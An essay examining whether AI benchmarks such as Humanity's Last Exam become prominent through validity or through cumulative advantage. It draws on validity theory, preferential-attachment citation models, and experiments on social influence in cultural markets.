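# Does the Prominence of AI Benchmarks Reflect Attention or Validity?

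## Benchmarks, prominence and validity defined

An AI benchmark is a set of test items and a scoring rule that a community uses to compare AI models. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to show that a new method works. Regulators have begun to use them too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a part in deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. Hundreds of benchmarks exist, but a few get most of the attention. Those few may measure something unusually well, but researchers also tend to use the benchmarks that other researchers already use. If that habit is the main reason a benchmark is prominent, its prominence is a poor guide to whether its scores deserve trust.

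### How a benchmark produces a score

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a convenient example because it is well known and simple in form. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released it in early 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics or holders of graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone near the tail of hummingbirds. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest call for a short exact answer. The organisers first put each question to several leading language models and discarded those the models could answer. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, and expert reviewers cut them down to the final set.

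To test a model, an evaluator sends it each question with a fixed instruction to set out its reasoning and then give a final answer. A second language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares that answer with the answer key, allowing for differences of form such as a fraction in place of a decimal. The score is the share of matches:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

Here *n* is the number of questions, and *c* is 1 if the answer to a question matches the key and 0 if it does not. OpenAI's o1 model scored 8.0% in the first tests, or about 200 right answers.

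A benchmark's scoring rule is as much a part of it as its questions. ImageNet, a long-dominant test of image classification, gave models five guesses per picture. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a model could therefore label a photograph of a miniature schnauzer as a schnauzer, a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan, and be scored as correct.

A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by their scores. Phan and colleagues' first table for HLE ran from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images. In November 2026, *InfiX-V1* (2026), the technical report of a new language model, listed four models with scores between 49% and 60% on the same benchmark, this time with tools. Freiesleben and Zezulka count the leaderboard as one component of a benchmark, but the two are worth distinguishing because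 the group that writes the questions may not be the one that decides which models and benchmarks appear in a ranking.

Eriksson and colleagues, adapting a definition by Raji and others, define a benchmark partly as something a community typically chooses as a shared framework for comparison. This definition already implies some use, but it does not explain why some benchmarks become dominant while others are used only modestly.

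### Four records of prominence

Prominence is how much attention a benchmark receives. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that no central record shows which benchmarks researchers run. Anyone studying prominence must therefore use indirect evidence, and each kind of evidence comes from a different activity.

A citation shows that one paper referred to the benchmark's paper. The citing paper may have used the test, mentioned it as background or criticized it. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) cautions that citation counts also vary with age, publication venue and the size of the research community. A benchmark also keeps its citations after everyone has stopped using it. A star on GitHub, a site where developers publish code, is only a bookmark that takes one click, and some older benchmarks have no official repository to star. Across 31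 safety benchmarks for language models, Chu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.47 between stars per day and citations per day (1 would mean the same order on both), so the two measures agree only partly.

Use in papers is closer to adoption, the decision to run a benchmark and report its score. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) counts the papers that used each dataset. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do a similar count with the technical reports of 117 models from 2025 and early 2026. They found scores for 61 models on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and for 56 on HLE, but for only 4 on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks from 2021. These counts miss unpublished runs.

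Mentions in model releases show which benchmarks a company chose to publicize. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark that 11 developers named when they announced 139 models in 2025. A mention is good evidence that a developer used a benchmark, but an omission is weak evidence that it didn't, since the developers probably ran many more tests than they reported.

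### What makes a benchmark valid

Validity is the degree to which scores support the claims that people make from them, above all the claim that the benchmark measures the ability it names. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow their account from the theory of psychological testing, and write it as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

An inference about a set of models depends on both a measurement of them and a set of assumptions. More ambitious inferences need more assumptions, and one false assumption can invalidate them. On this view, the same scores can be valid for one purpose and not for another. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept their order. ImageNet scores are thus decent evidence that one model classifies images better than another, but much poorer evidence of how many images either will get right.

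*Construct validity* is the part of validity that concerns whether a benchmark measures the ability it names. In one item from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage does not give enough information to tell. A model that picks John may have learned a stereotype from its training data, or it may just reason badly, in which case the test counts a reasoning failure as bias.

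Two checks help to tell such cases apart. *Convergent validity* requires a benchmark to agree with other tests of the same concept. Two bias tests, for instance, should rank roughly the same models highest. *Discriminant validity* requires it to agree less with tests of different concepts. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both checks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The ranking by BBQ accuracy failed the discriminant check because its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks. OR-Bench, which tests whether models turn down harmless requests, passed because its ranking correlated far more with those of similar tests than with those of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension tests.

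Neither check is decisive. Few if any benchmarks have been properly validated, so the benchmark used as the standard may itself be invalid, and two bias tests may disagree only because their designers define bias differently.

Validity is only one part of benchmark quality, which also includes correct answers, working code, documentation and statistical precision. A benchmark can have all of these and still measure the wrong thing. An accurate answer key is the most tempting substitute for validity, because anyone with the expertise can check it. Baack and colleagues report that FutureHouse, a research organisation, reviewed HLE in July 2025 and found that published evidence directly conflicted with the answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. Errors on that scale damage validity, but a perfect key would not establish that the questions test deep reasoning rather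 than knowledge of obscure facts, and BBQ's problem is unrelated to wrong answers.

Working code is even less directly related to validity, because code that runs without modification can still measure the wrong thing. Chu and colleagues could run only 39% of the safety benchmarks they examined without modification, which may make results from different laboratories hard to compare.

Another property of a benchmark is its power to separate models. Zhu and colleagues measure this partly by the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the range between the best and worst scores. They call their overall measure "capability discrimination", which is unrelated to discriminant validity, a term that concerns differences between concepts rather than models. A test of how many digits of pi a model can recite might separate models well, but it would support no claim about mathematical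 ability. A benchmark still needs some power to separate models. GPT-4o and Grok 2 were 0.3 points apart on the first HLE table, a difference of seven or eight questions, and Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small changes in scores so close to zero.

Two invented cases show that a benchmark's fame and validity can differ widely. In the first, a celebrated laboratory publishes a test of legal reasoning with 1,000 multiple-choice questions in the style of a bar examination. The answer key has no errors, the code runs, and current models score from 30% to 90%. But the question writers kept the wrong options short, so a program that always picks the longest option scores 85%. The test is therefore invalid as a measure of legal reasoning, though it is well made in most respects. It still becomes famous, and within a year every major model release quotes it.

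Now suppose four tenancy lawyers write a test of 200 questions about residential leases. Models' scores on it closely predict the grades other lawyers give the same models' advice on real leases, without knowing which model wrote it. The scores have little relation to scores on general knowledge. The four lawyers present the test at a small workshop, and their paper receives nine citations. The test is valid for its one narrow claim, but almost nobody has heard of it.

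The stories prove only that such cases are possible, but the first is plausible. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

### The argument from attention

Sociologists of science use the terms "cumulative advantage" and "Matthew effect" for a process in which an item's past success makes its further success more likely. Preferential attachment is the mathematical form of this idea. Applying the idea to benchmarks gives an argument with three premises.

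1. Prominence is very unequal.
2. Of two benchmarks with equal merit, the one with more past prominence gains more later adoption.
3. Adoption responds only weakly to validity.

Therefore the prominence of benchmarks reflects attention more than validity.

The first premise has support from more than one field. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* found that the top 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others together. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of models for data about the Earth's surface, reports a Gini coefficient of 0.51 for benchmark use, where 0 means all benchmarks are used equally and 1 means a single benchmark gets all the use. Unequal use doesn't by itself establish a cause, because it would also arise if some benchmarks were much better than others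 and researchers chose carefully among them.

The argument depends most on the second premise, which is also the hardest to test because doing so requires comparing what happened to a benchmark with what would have happened had it started out obscure. Correlations do not settle this. Chu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with a highly cited author gather citations faster (a rank correlation of 0.71 with the h-index, a standard measure of a researcher's citation record). They leave open whether reputation draws the attention or prominent researchers do better work.

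HLE is a suggestive case for the third premise. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of its mentions in 2025 release announcements came after FutureHouse published its criticism, so the criticism did not end the benchmark's use. But nobody can tell from that figure how many mentions HLE would have had without the criticism, and disputed answers in two subjects are only one part of validity.

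The premises support the conclusion only in combination. If past prominence leads to adoption but adopters also care a good deal about validity, valid benchmarks will tend to take the early lead, and attention will then make them more prominent. If adopters ignore validity and past prominence doesn't affect adoption, something other than attention must explain which benchmarks lead. Even if true, the conclusion is about benchmarks as a group, so it doesn't show that any particular famous benchmark is invalid.

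### Rival explanations

Alternatively, a benchmark may win users on merit, because it is harder, broader or easier to run than its competitors. Chu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with runnable code gained citations significantly faster than those with no accessible code, but that tidier code made no detectable difference. This is consistent with a community that rewards usefulness, though being useful in this sense is not the same as being valid.

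Companies may also choose benchmarks strategically. In Baack and colleagues' data, 63.2% of the benchmarks appear in only one developer's announcements, and OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had created itself. Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, but only 53.7% of the announcements that feature it present it as a test of coding. If firms pick the tests that make their models look good, then mentions in releases reflect the marketing interests of a few companies, and neither the tests' merit nor imitation of other developers explains much.

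The value of a shared standard is the most awkward rival explanation, because it makes the second premise true for a different reason. *InfiX-V1* gives an unusually explicit example. Its developers scored 44 candidate benchmarks and sub-tests on noise, reliability, redundancy and popularity, and kept 23. Four of those fell below their own quality floor: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ (a stricter version of HumanEval) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). The developers kept these four because without them nobody could compare the new model's scores with published ones, and they told readers not to over-interpret small differences on them. Past adoption clearly raised later adoption here, because mediocre benchmarks that everybody used were more useful for comparison than good ones that nobody used. A lack of attention to quality cannot be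 the reason, since the developers had looked at the alternatives and measured the defects.

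## How cumulative advantage works in citation models

The idea that past prominence brings further prominence, even between items of equal merit, began as a claim about people. The sociologist Robert Merton named it in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. Later writers turned the idea into mathematical models, which differ on how much an early start matters and whether a better latecomer can catch up. The models therefore make different predictions for benchmarks.

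### From scientists to papers

Merton relied mainly on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who described two situations in which eminent scientists got too much credit. Readers remembered the famous name when a famous scientist published with an unknown one, and the famous scientist usually got the recognition when the two made the same discovery independently. Early in his career, one physicist saw a famous man praised for something the physicist had also worked out. He later suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas.

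The same habit affects what scientists read. Merton noted that any one chemist read only about half of 1% of the articles in chemistry journals, so scientists needed cues about what to read, such as an author's name. He retold a story about the physicist Lord Rayleigh, whose name had gone missing from a manuscript. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. Merton argued that a famous name still carried some information about quality, because eminent scientists often held back their weaker papers.

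Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, applied the idea to papers in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). He began with a game that uses 1,000 identical urns, each holding one red ball and one black. A player draws from each urn until a black ball comes up. Each red ball counts as a success and goes back into the urn with an extra red ball, so the chance of success rises from 1/2 on the first draw to 2/3 after one success and 3/4 after two. About 500 urns end with no successes, while about ten have 99 or more. Because the urns were identical at the start, luck and reinforcement produced all of the inequality.

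In Price's game, success raises the chance of more success, but failure carries no penalty, because the game treats an uncited paper as one that hasn't been cited yet. The game is therefore milder than the Gospel verse, which also takes away from those who have little.

### The model step by step

If a paper's chance of being cited were strictly proportional to its past citations, a new paper would never get its first, so Price's model counts publication itself as one citation. In *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, Newman (2008) lets this starting value be any positive number, called *a* here.

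Suppose each new paper cites *m* earlier ones, and the chance that it picks a given paper is proportional to *k* + *a*, where *k* is the number of citations that paper has so far. Once *t* papers exist they have made about *mt* citations, so *k* + *a* summed over all papers is *mt* + *at*, or (*m* + *a*)*t*. The next paper adds *m* citations. On average, therefore, paper *i* gains citations at the rate

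$$\frac{dk_i}{dt} = \frac{m\,(k_i + a)}{(m+a)\,t}$$

In other words, a 1% growth in the literature raises *k* + *a* by *m*/(*m* + *a*) of 1%. Paper *i* starts with no citations when *t* = *i*, and solving the equation from that point gives its expected citations:

$$k_i(t) = a\left[\left(\frac{t}{i}\right)^{m/(m+a)} - 1\right]$$

The same formula gives the spread of citations across the field. Setting it equal to some number *K* and solving for *i* shows which papers have more than *K* citations. They are the earliest ones, and they make up a fraction

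$$\left(1 + \frac{K}{a}\right)^{-(1 + a/m)}$$

of the total. For large *K* this fraction falls as *K* to the power −(1 + *a*/*m*). The fraction of papers with exactly *k* citations falls one power faster:

$$p_k \sim k^{-(2 + a/m)}$$

This distribution is a power law with tail exponent 2 + *a*/*m*. The smaller the exponent, the more common very highly cited papers are. The approximation used here assumes every paper receives exactly its expected number of citations, but Newman's exact solution, which allows for chance, has the same exponent.

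For a field of 10,000 papers with *m* = 10 and *a* = 1, the power in the formula is 10/11. The tenth paper's expected citation count is 1,000 to the power 10/11, minus 1, which is about 533. The expected count is about 65 for the 100th paper, about 7 for the 1,000th, and less than one for the 5,000th. These differences don't reflect quality, because the model has no term for it. The tail exponent is 2.1, so papers with 100 citations are a little over four times as common as papers with 200.

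Age alone would produce a much smaller gap. If each new paper cited ten earlier papers at random, paper *i* would receive an expected *m* ln(*t*/*i*) citations, which is about 69 for the tenth paper and 23 for the 1,000th. Reinforcement raises this three-to-one ratio to about 75 to one.

These are averages, and individual papers vary widely around them. An early date is a large advantage but doesn't guarantee many citations. When *a* = 1, Newman's solution implies that the tenth paper has about one chance in six of ending with fewer than 100 citations, while the 1,000th has roughly one chance in 700 of reaching 50.

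Price, who devised the model, doubted that reinforcement alone could explain citation counts. He estimated that each past success produced only about 0.07 new ones a year, so a paper would need some 14 successes before it could expect one citation annually. The most cited paper of his day, published by Lowry and others in 1951, had 29,655 citations between 1961 and 1972, while the runner-up had 6,281. At his estimated rate, Price wrote, "it would take far too long for Lowry to become Lowry". He proposed that other scientists judge a paper soon after it appears, and that this judgement produces a first pulse of citations which usually determines how the paper is cited later. He took the size of the pulse as a measure of quality. His explanation therefore gave quality a large role at the start, with reinforcement amplifying its effect.

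### First-mover advantage

In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert independently arrived at a special case of the same model, with *a* equal to *m*. They called the mechanism preferential attachment, and it became the standard explanation for networks in which a few items have most of the links. Newman derived a less familiar consequence, which he called the first-mover advantage. If the model is right, the first papers in a field should collect citations far faster than later ones, more or less regardless of what they contain, and should keep doing so indefinitely.

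Newman tested the formula on 2,407 papers about the theory of networks from 1998 to 2008. The earliest tenth averaged 101 citations, the second tenth, published only a little later, averaged 26, and the most recent tenth averaged 0.08. The formula fitted this decline well, even though Newman had already fixed its two constants from the overall distribution of citations and had nothing left to adjust. However, he had assembled the data from five early, well-cited papers and the papers that cited them, so the set was bound to include some very highly cited early papers, which raised the average for the earliest tenth.

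Other evidence also suggests that earlier papers have a citation advantage. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) compares Barabási and Albert's founding paper with 692 later papers that have "scale-free networks" in their titles. The founding paper had about 9.8 times as many citations as the trend among the later papers implied, close to the ratio that a related model predicts for the first item in a field. *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) paired similar physics papers and found that the earlier one tended to get more citations.

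One exception is the literature on adult neural stem cells, where Newman found no first-mover effect and citations rose only in proportion to a paper's age. He attributed this to the papers being part of a larger and older literature on neural stem cells, so the first of them had never been the only relevant work to cite. Similarly, the first benchmark to measure an ability is a first mover in the model's sense, but a new programming benchmark that joins dozens of others is not.

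Newman also found late papers that received far more citations than the model predicts. One from 2006 had only 63 citations, but this was 7.2 standard deviations above the average for papers of about the same date. The most cited paper in the set had 2,623 citations, which was 7.1 standard deviations above the average for its date. He suggested that comparing papers only with their contemporaries might be a better way to find outstanding ones, since it removes the effect of publication date.

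Being available for longer accounts for part of any old benchmark's lead, so that lead is weaker evidence of reinforcement than it seems. In *Statistics of Lead Changes in Popularity-Driven Systems*, Krapivsky and Redner simulated growing networks and tracked which item had the most links. When new items attached to existing ones in proportion to their links, the leader was one of the ten earliest items about 90% of the time, and the first item had a 28% chance of never losing the lead. When new items attached at random, the leader was still usually an early one. In a network of 100,000, an item outside the first 100 had only about a 1% chance of leading.

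### Stronger and weaker reinforcement

The models so far assume that an item's chance of getting a new link is proportional to the number of links it already has, *k*. *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, by Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, works out what happens when the chance is proportional to *k* raised to some power γ. If γ is 1/2, an item with 100 links is about three times as likely to get the next link as an item with ten. If γ is 1 it is ten times as likely, and if γ is 3/2 it is about 32 times as likely.

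In the linear case, where γ is 1, the two items grow by the same percentage, so the leader stays ahead but its relative lead does not grow. If γ is below 1 (sublinear attachment), the leader grows by a smaller percentage than the others, and very large items become much rarer than they would be under a power law. If γ is above 1 (superlinear attachment), the leader grows by a larger percentage than the others, and its advantage compounds until one item is linked to nearly all the rest. If γ is above 2, there is some chance that the first item receives every link ever made. *Connectivity transitions in networks with super-linear preferential attachment* later proved the main results for the superlinear case.

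Among items of equal merit, only superlinear attachment lets one item get nearly all the links. Linear attachment produces great inequality, but the leader's share of all links shrinks towards zero as the network grows. Citations look more like the linear case. Among the 783,339 papers Krapivsky and colleagues examined, the most cited had 8,904 of about 6.7 million citations, or about 0.13%. That figure is consistent with linear attachment, but also with a sublinear exponent of about 0.86.

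The exponent is hard to measure. Perc (2014) warns in *The Matthew effect in empirical data* that a power law is not enough to establish preferential attachment, because many other processes produce one. Researchers instead need dated records, so they can group items by how many links they have at one moment, count the new links each group gains over the next period, and see how steeply the gains rise with the starting number. Even then, exponents between 0.8 and 1 give almost the same distribution for items with up to 1,000 links. Superlinear growth is also easy to miss. Krapivsky and Krioukov (2008) showed in *Scale-free networks as preasymptotic regimes of superlinear preferential attachment* that a network that one item will eventually dominate can look like an ordinary power law for a very long time. There are only hundreds or thousands of AI benchmarks, so the absence of a single dominant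 benchmark today would not rule out superlinear attachment.

### Fitness and the better latecomer

All these models assume that the items are equally good. Bianconi and Barabási dropped this assumption in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*. They gave each item a fixed fitness, η, and made the chance of a new link proportional to fitness multiplied by existing links. An item that arrives at time *t*₀ then has links in proportion to

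$$\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{\eta/C}$$

where *C* depends on the mix of fitness values in the network. If fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, *C* is about 1.255. An item of fitness 0.5 then grows with an exponent of 0.40, and one of fitness 0.9 with an exponent of 0.72. The fitter item must eventually overtake, however late it starts.

Overtaking may take a very long time, though. Suppose the item of fitness 0.5 is the tenth to arrive. If the item of fitness 0.9 is the 100th, it takes the lead when the network has about 1,800 items. If it is the 1,000th, it takes the lead at about 316,000 items, so arriving ten times later delays the overtaking by a factor of nearly 180. In a small or young field, the better item might stay behind for as long as the ranking matters.

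In Bianconi and Barabási's model, "fitness" refers to anything that attracts links apart from the links an item already has. They mention marketing alongside good content when they discuss web pages. A benchmark can therefore have high fitness without being valid.

Differences in fitness also complicate the rule that one item can dominate only when attachment is superlinear. In *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, Bianconi and Barabási argued that even under linear attachment the fittest item can keep a fixed share of all links as the network grows. This happens when items of very high fitness are sufficiently rare. (The title refers to a state of matter in which a large share of the particles settle at the lowest energy level, because the equations are the same.)

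Mathematicians later confirmed part of this claim and changed its meaning. In *First to Market is not Everything*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) proved that the model has three regimes. If all items are equally fit, the early ones collect the most links. If fitness varies and high values are reasonably common, fitter items grow faster but none keeps a fixed share. If high values are rare, a constant fraction of links concentrates outside the bulk of the items, but it keeps moving to newer and fitter ones. *Dynamics of condensation in growing complex networks* (2008) likewise concludes that the concentrated links cannot simply belong to the fittest item, and that any item that set a new fitness record could hold them. These results fit a succession of leaders better than a single permanent one. *On leaders and condensates in a growing network* (2010) examines an extreme case of the model,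 in which the fittest item so far receives every new link until a fitter one arrives.

### Ageing

Most papers eventually stop attracting citations, which none of the models above allows for. Price thought the decline was very slow, with a paper's chance of citation falling only about tenfold in a century. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, made it a central part of their model. In their account the chance of a citation depends on past citations multiplied by fitness and by an ageing term that rises after publication and then fades. A paper's citations *t* years after publication are

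$$c_i(t) = m\left[\exp\!\left(\lambda_i\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right) - 1\right]$$

Here λ is the paper's fitness relative to other papers, μ sets how soon its citations arrive, and σ sets how long they keep coming. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as time passes. Once it reaches 1, both timing terms drop out and the lifetime total is

$$c_i^{\infty} = m\left(e^{\lambda_i} - 1\right)$$

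With *m* set at 30, as in the paper, a relative fitness of 1 gives a total of about 52 citations and a relative fitness of 2 gives about 192, regardless of how quickly the early citations arrive.

Wang and colleagues tested this on papers with an estimated relative fitness of about 1 from *Physical Review B*, *PNAS* and *Cell*, three journals of very different prestige. The *Cell* papers had more citations at first and the *Physical Review B* papers had fewer, but by year 20 the totals had converged. By contrast, papers that had equal citations after two years diverged in later years. The team also fitted the model to the first five years of citations for *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s, and 93.5% of the papers were still within the predicted range 25 years later. Preferential attachment was still necessary, because without it the model fitted papers with few citations but not those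 with a moderate or large number.

The convergence shows that a journal's initial boost can fade among papers with the same estimated fitness. It doesn't show that fitness measures quality or that merit wins out over early attention, because the authors estimate fitness from the citation record itself and describe it as the community's collective response to a paper. If a famous name wins a paper extra citations throughout its life, those citations raise its estimated fitness.

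The model also cannot predict revivals, such as the surge in citations to Erdős and Rényi's work on random networks some four decades after publication, when network science emerged. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) points out that the model also assumes linear attachment and keeps each item's fitness constant. The assumption of constant fitness is a bigger problem for benchmarks than the inability to predict revivals, because a benchmark's usefulness depends on the AI models it has to compare, and its fitness can drop suddenly when those models improve.

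### Predictions for benchmarks

These models can be applied to benchmarks by counting uses in papers and technical reports instead of citations. In Price's model, every new paper can itself be cited, but most papers that use a benchmark do not introduce one. The formula still works if *m* stands for the average number of uses per new benchmark. With ten uses per benchmark, *a* = 1 and 500 benchmarks, the expected number of uses is about 65 for the fifth benchmark to appear and less than one for the 250th. If the number of new benchmarks grows faster than the number of uses, *m* falls, the tail exponent 2 + *a*/*m* rises, and extreme prominence becomes rarer. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) simulated benchmark choice and likewise found that the arrival rate of new benchmarks had the largest effect on concentration.

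| Model | Weight of early release | Can a better latecomer overtake? | Can one benchmark win outright? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attachment, equal merit | Very large and permanent | Only by luck, since merit has no effect | No, the leader's share shrinks as more benchmarks appear |
| Sublinear attachment, equal merit | Smaller, since the leader's percentage growth slows | Only by luck | No |
| Superlinear attachment, equal merit | Very large, because early leads lock in | Hardly ever, once a leader has pulled away | Yes, it takes nearly all new uses |
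| Linear attachment with fitness | Large at first, then fading | Yes, if it is fitter, but perhaps very slowly | Usually not; if high fitness is rare, a fixed share of uses passes to ever fitter newcomers |
| Fitness with ageing | Affects when uses come, not the lifetime total | Yes, if it is fitter | No, since each benchmark's total is finite |

Early benchmarks should lead under almost every model, even under random choice, so their lead does little to distinguish the models. Comparing benchmarks of the same age is more useful. Under the equal-merit models, two benchmarks released together should differ only through luck and its cumulative effects, whereas under the fitness models the gap should follow lasting differences between them. But a benchmark that got lucky in its first months can look just like one that was fitter all along. Telling them apart requires an experiment that randomly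 gives some items an early boost.

A better test of the simplest model is whether newer benchmarks overtake older ones. Under linear attachment with equal merit and no ageing, a well-established benchmark should keep gaining uses faster than almost any newcomer. However, in the technical reports that Zhu and colleagues examined, far fewer recent models had scores on HumanEval than on the much newer AIME 2025. Past prominence may still help a benchmark, but prominence did not last indefinitely in these reports, so any model of benchmark use must include differences in fitness, ageing or both.

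## Whether reinforcement or quality makes some papers famous

If early luck attracted further success, a few papers would become famous and most would stay obscure. The same would happen if some papers were simply much better than others. Price's urn game, in which identical urns gain a red ball with every success, shows how completely the two explanations can overlap. Suppose instead that the player never adds a ball, and that each urn has its own fixed chance of success, *p*, with these chances ranging evenly from 0 to 1. The share of urns that succeed exactly *k* times before they fail is then

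$$\int_0^1 p^k(1-p)\,dp = \frac{1}{(k+1)(k+2)}$$

Price's original game gives exactly the same shares as the new game, but its inequality comes from luck and reinforcement. In the new game, most of the inequality comes from differences between the urns.

Even a record of every draw would not show which game was played. In the second game, urns that succeed on the first draw succeed on the next one two-thirds of the time, because most of the poor urns have already failed. The rate is also two-thirds in Price's game, but because of the extra red ball. The test for preferential attachment that Perc describes would therefore give a positive result in both games.

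Only an intervention can distinguish the two games. If the player picks some urns at random and credits each with an unearned success, the chance of success on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3 in Price's game, because the credit adds a red ball to the urn. In the game with fixed chances, it stays at 1/2 on average.

Small differences in quality can produce large differences in success. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, note that a great book costs about the same as an average one, so readers have no reason to settle for second best. They use Harry Potter to show how hard it is to separate quality from luck. Eight publishers rejected the first book, which suggests that luck played a part in its success, but a fan can reply that the publishers misjudged what readers wanted. Settling the argument would require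 rerunning history several times from the day of publication.

### Rerunning history in a music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did something close to this with songs. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero. They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world. In the first run the songs appeared in random order, and in the second the most downloaded songs came first.

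The counts changed what people listened to. In the first run, participants had about a 20% chance of playing the most popular song in their world and a 7% chance of playing one of average popularity. In the second run, these figures were almost 50% and about 5%. Salganik and Watts report that downloads also became more unequal, with a Gini coefficient that ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds in the first run and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. The coefficient was 0.19 among participants in the second run who chose without seeing any counts.

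The eight worlds also disagreed about which songs were hits. Salganik and colleagues measured this disagreement, for each song *i*, by the average gap between its market shares in two different worlds:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k} \left|m_{ij} - m_{ik}\right|$$

Here *m* is the song's share of all downloads in a world, and 28 is the number of pairs among eight worlds. The gaps in share between worlds were larger than those between groups who chose alone, even though the songs were the same and the researchers had assigned people at random. Songs that were most popular among people choosing alone rarely did badly, and the least popular rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

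Appeal still mattered. Songs that ranked high on average across the eight worlds in the first run also ranked high in the second, with a correlation of 0.93, so averaging over many worlds gives a fairly stable order. A real market runs only once, and a song's rank in a single world was a much less reliable guide to that order.

The experiment's measure of quality is open to question. Salganik and colleagues used a song's popularity among people who could not see the counts, which Salganik and Watts later preferred to call "appeal". Appeal depends heavily on the audience. When they repeated the experiment with 2,930 mostly older participants, the songs' appeal to this group had a correlation of only 0.37 with their appeal to the younger one. The equivalent for benchmarks would be how often researchers would pick each one if they could not see what others used, which is closer to fitness than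 to validity.

The second run also changed two things at once. Sorting the songs by popularity made their popularity more visible, but it put the popular songs at the top of the page, where people might have clicked on them even without knowing they were popular. The first run did not have this problem, and its effects were smaller.

The repeat with older participants supports the main result, since inequality was again higher where people could see the counts. But outcomes differed less between worlds than in the second run. Salganik and Watts suspect this is because participants listened to more songs, an average of 7.2 rather than 3.5, so few appealing songs went unnoticed. The median participant in the original experiment had listened to only one song.

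*Leading the Herd astray* reports a further experiment, with 12,207 people, that tested whether false popularity could become real. The researchers inverted the songs' true popularity and showed the false ranking to new participants. Most songs gained or lost popularity in line with the false ranking, but the ranking was not self-fulfilling for the market as a whole.

### Giving early success at random

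The music market was artificial, and its participants had little at stake. In 2014 Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues published experiments on four real websites, where they gave randomly chosen people an early success and followed what happened next. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes the designs and most of the results.

| Website | What the experimenters gave | Later success without it | Later success with it |
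|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | A donation to 100 of 200 new projects | 1.11 further donations | 2.49 further donations |
| Epinions (product reviews) | A "very helpful" rating to some of 305 new reviews | 11.4 further positive ratings | 14.9 further positive ratings |
| Wikipedia | An award to some of 521 very active editors | Fewer further awards | More further awards |
| Change.org (petitions) | Twelve signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions | 1.74 further signatures | 2.32 further signatures |

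On Kickstarter, 70% of the projects that received a gift from the experimenters later attracted a donor other than the experimenters, compared with 39% of the rest. The experimenters chose the recipients at random, so hidden differences in quality are unlikely to explain the gap. The result for petitions was not statistically significant.

Larger gifts did not help proportionally more. In a second Kickstarter experiment, 32% of projects without a gift attracted a donor, compared with 74% of those given one donation and 87% of those given four. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. This looks like sublinear reinforcement, but the share of projects that attract a donor is capped at 100%. The measure also shows how a project gets started, and gives little evidence of how a project with 500 donors pulls ahead of one with 50. Soong Moon Kang, one of the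 researchers, said in a university press release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), that help had much more effect on people who started with very little.

Early success can also change the work itself. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, gave awards to randomly chosen Wikipedia editors and found that the recipients became 60% more productive. Recipients were also six times as likely as other editors to receive further awards, some of which may have recognised the extra work. A Kickstarter donation brings a project nearer to its goal, which gives later donors a practical reason to contribute. In both cases, early success can lead to further success without people overrating the same piece of work.

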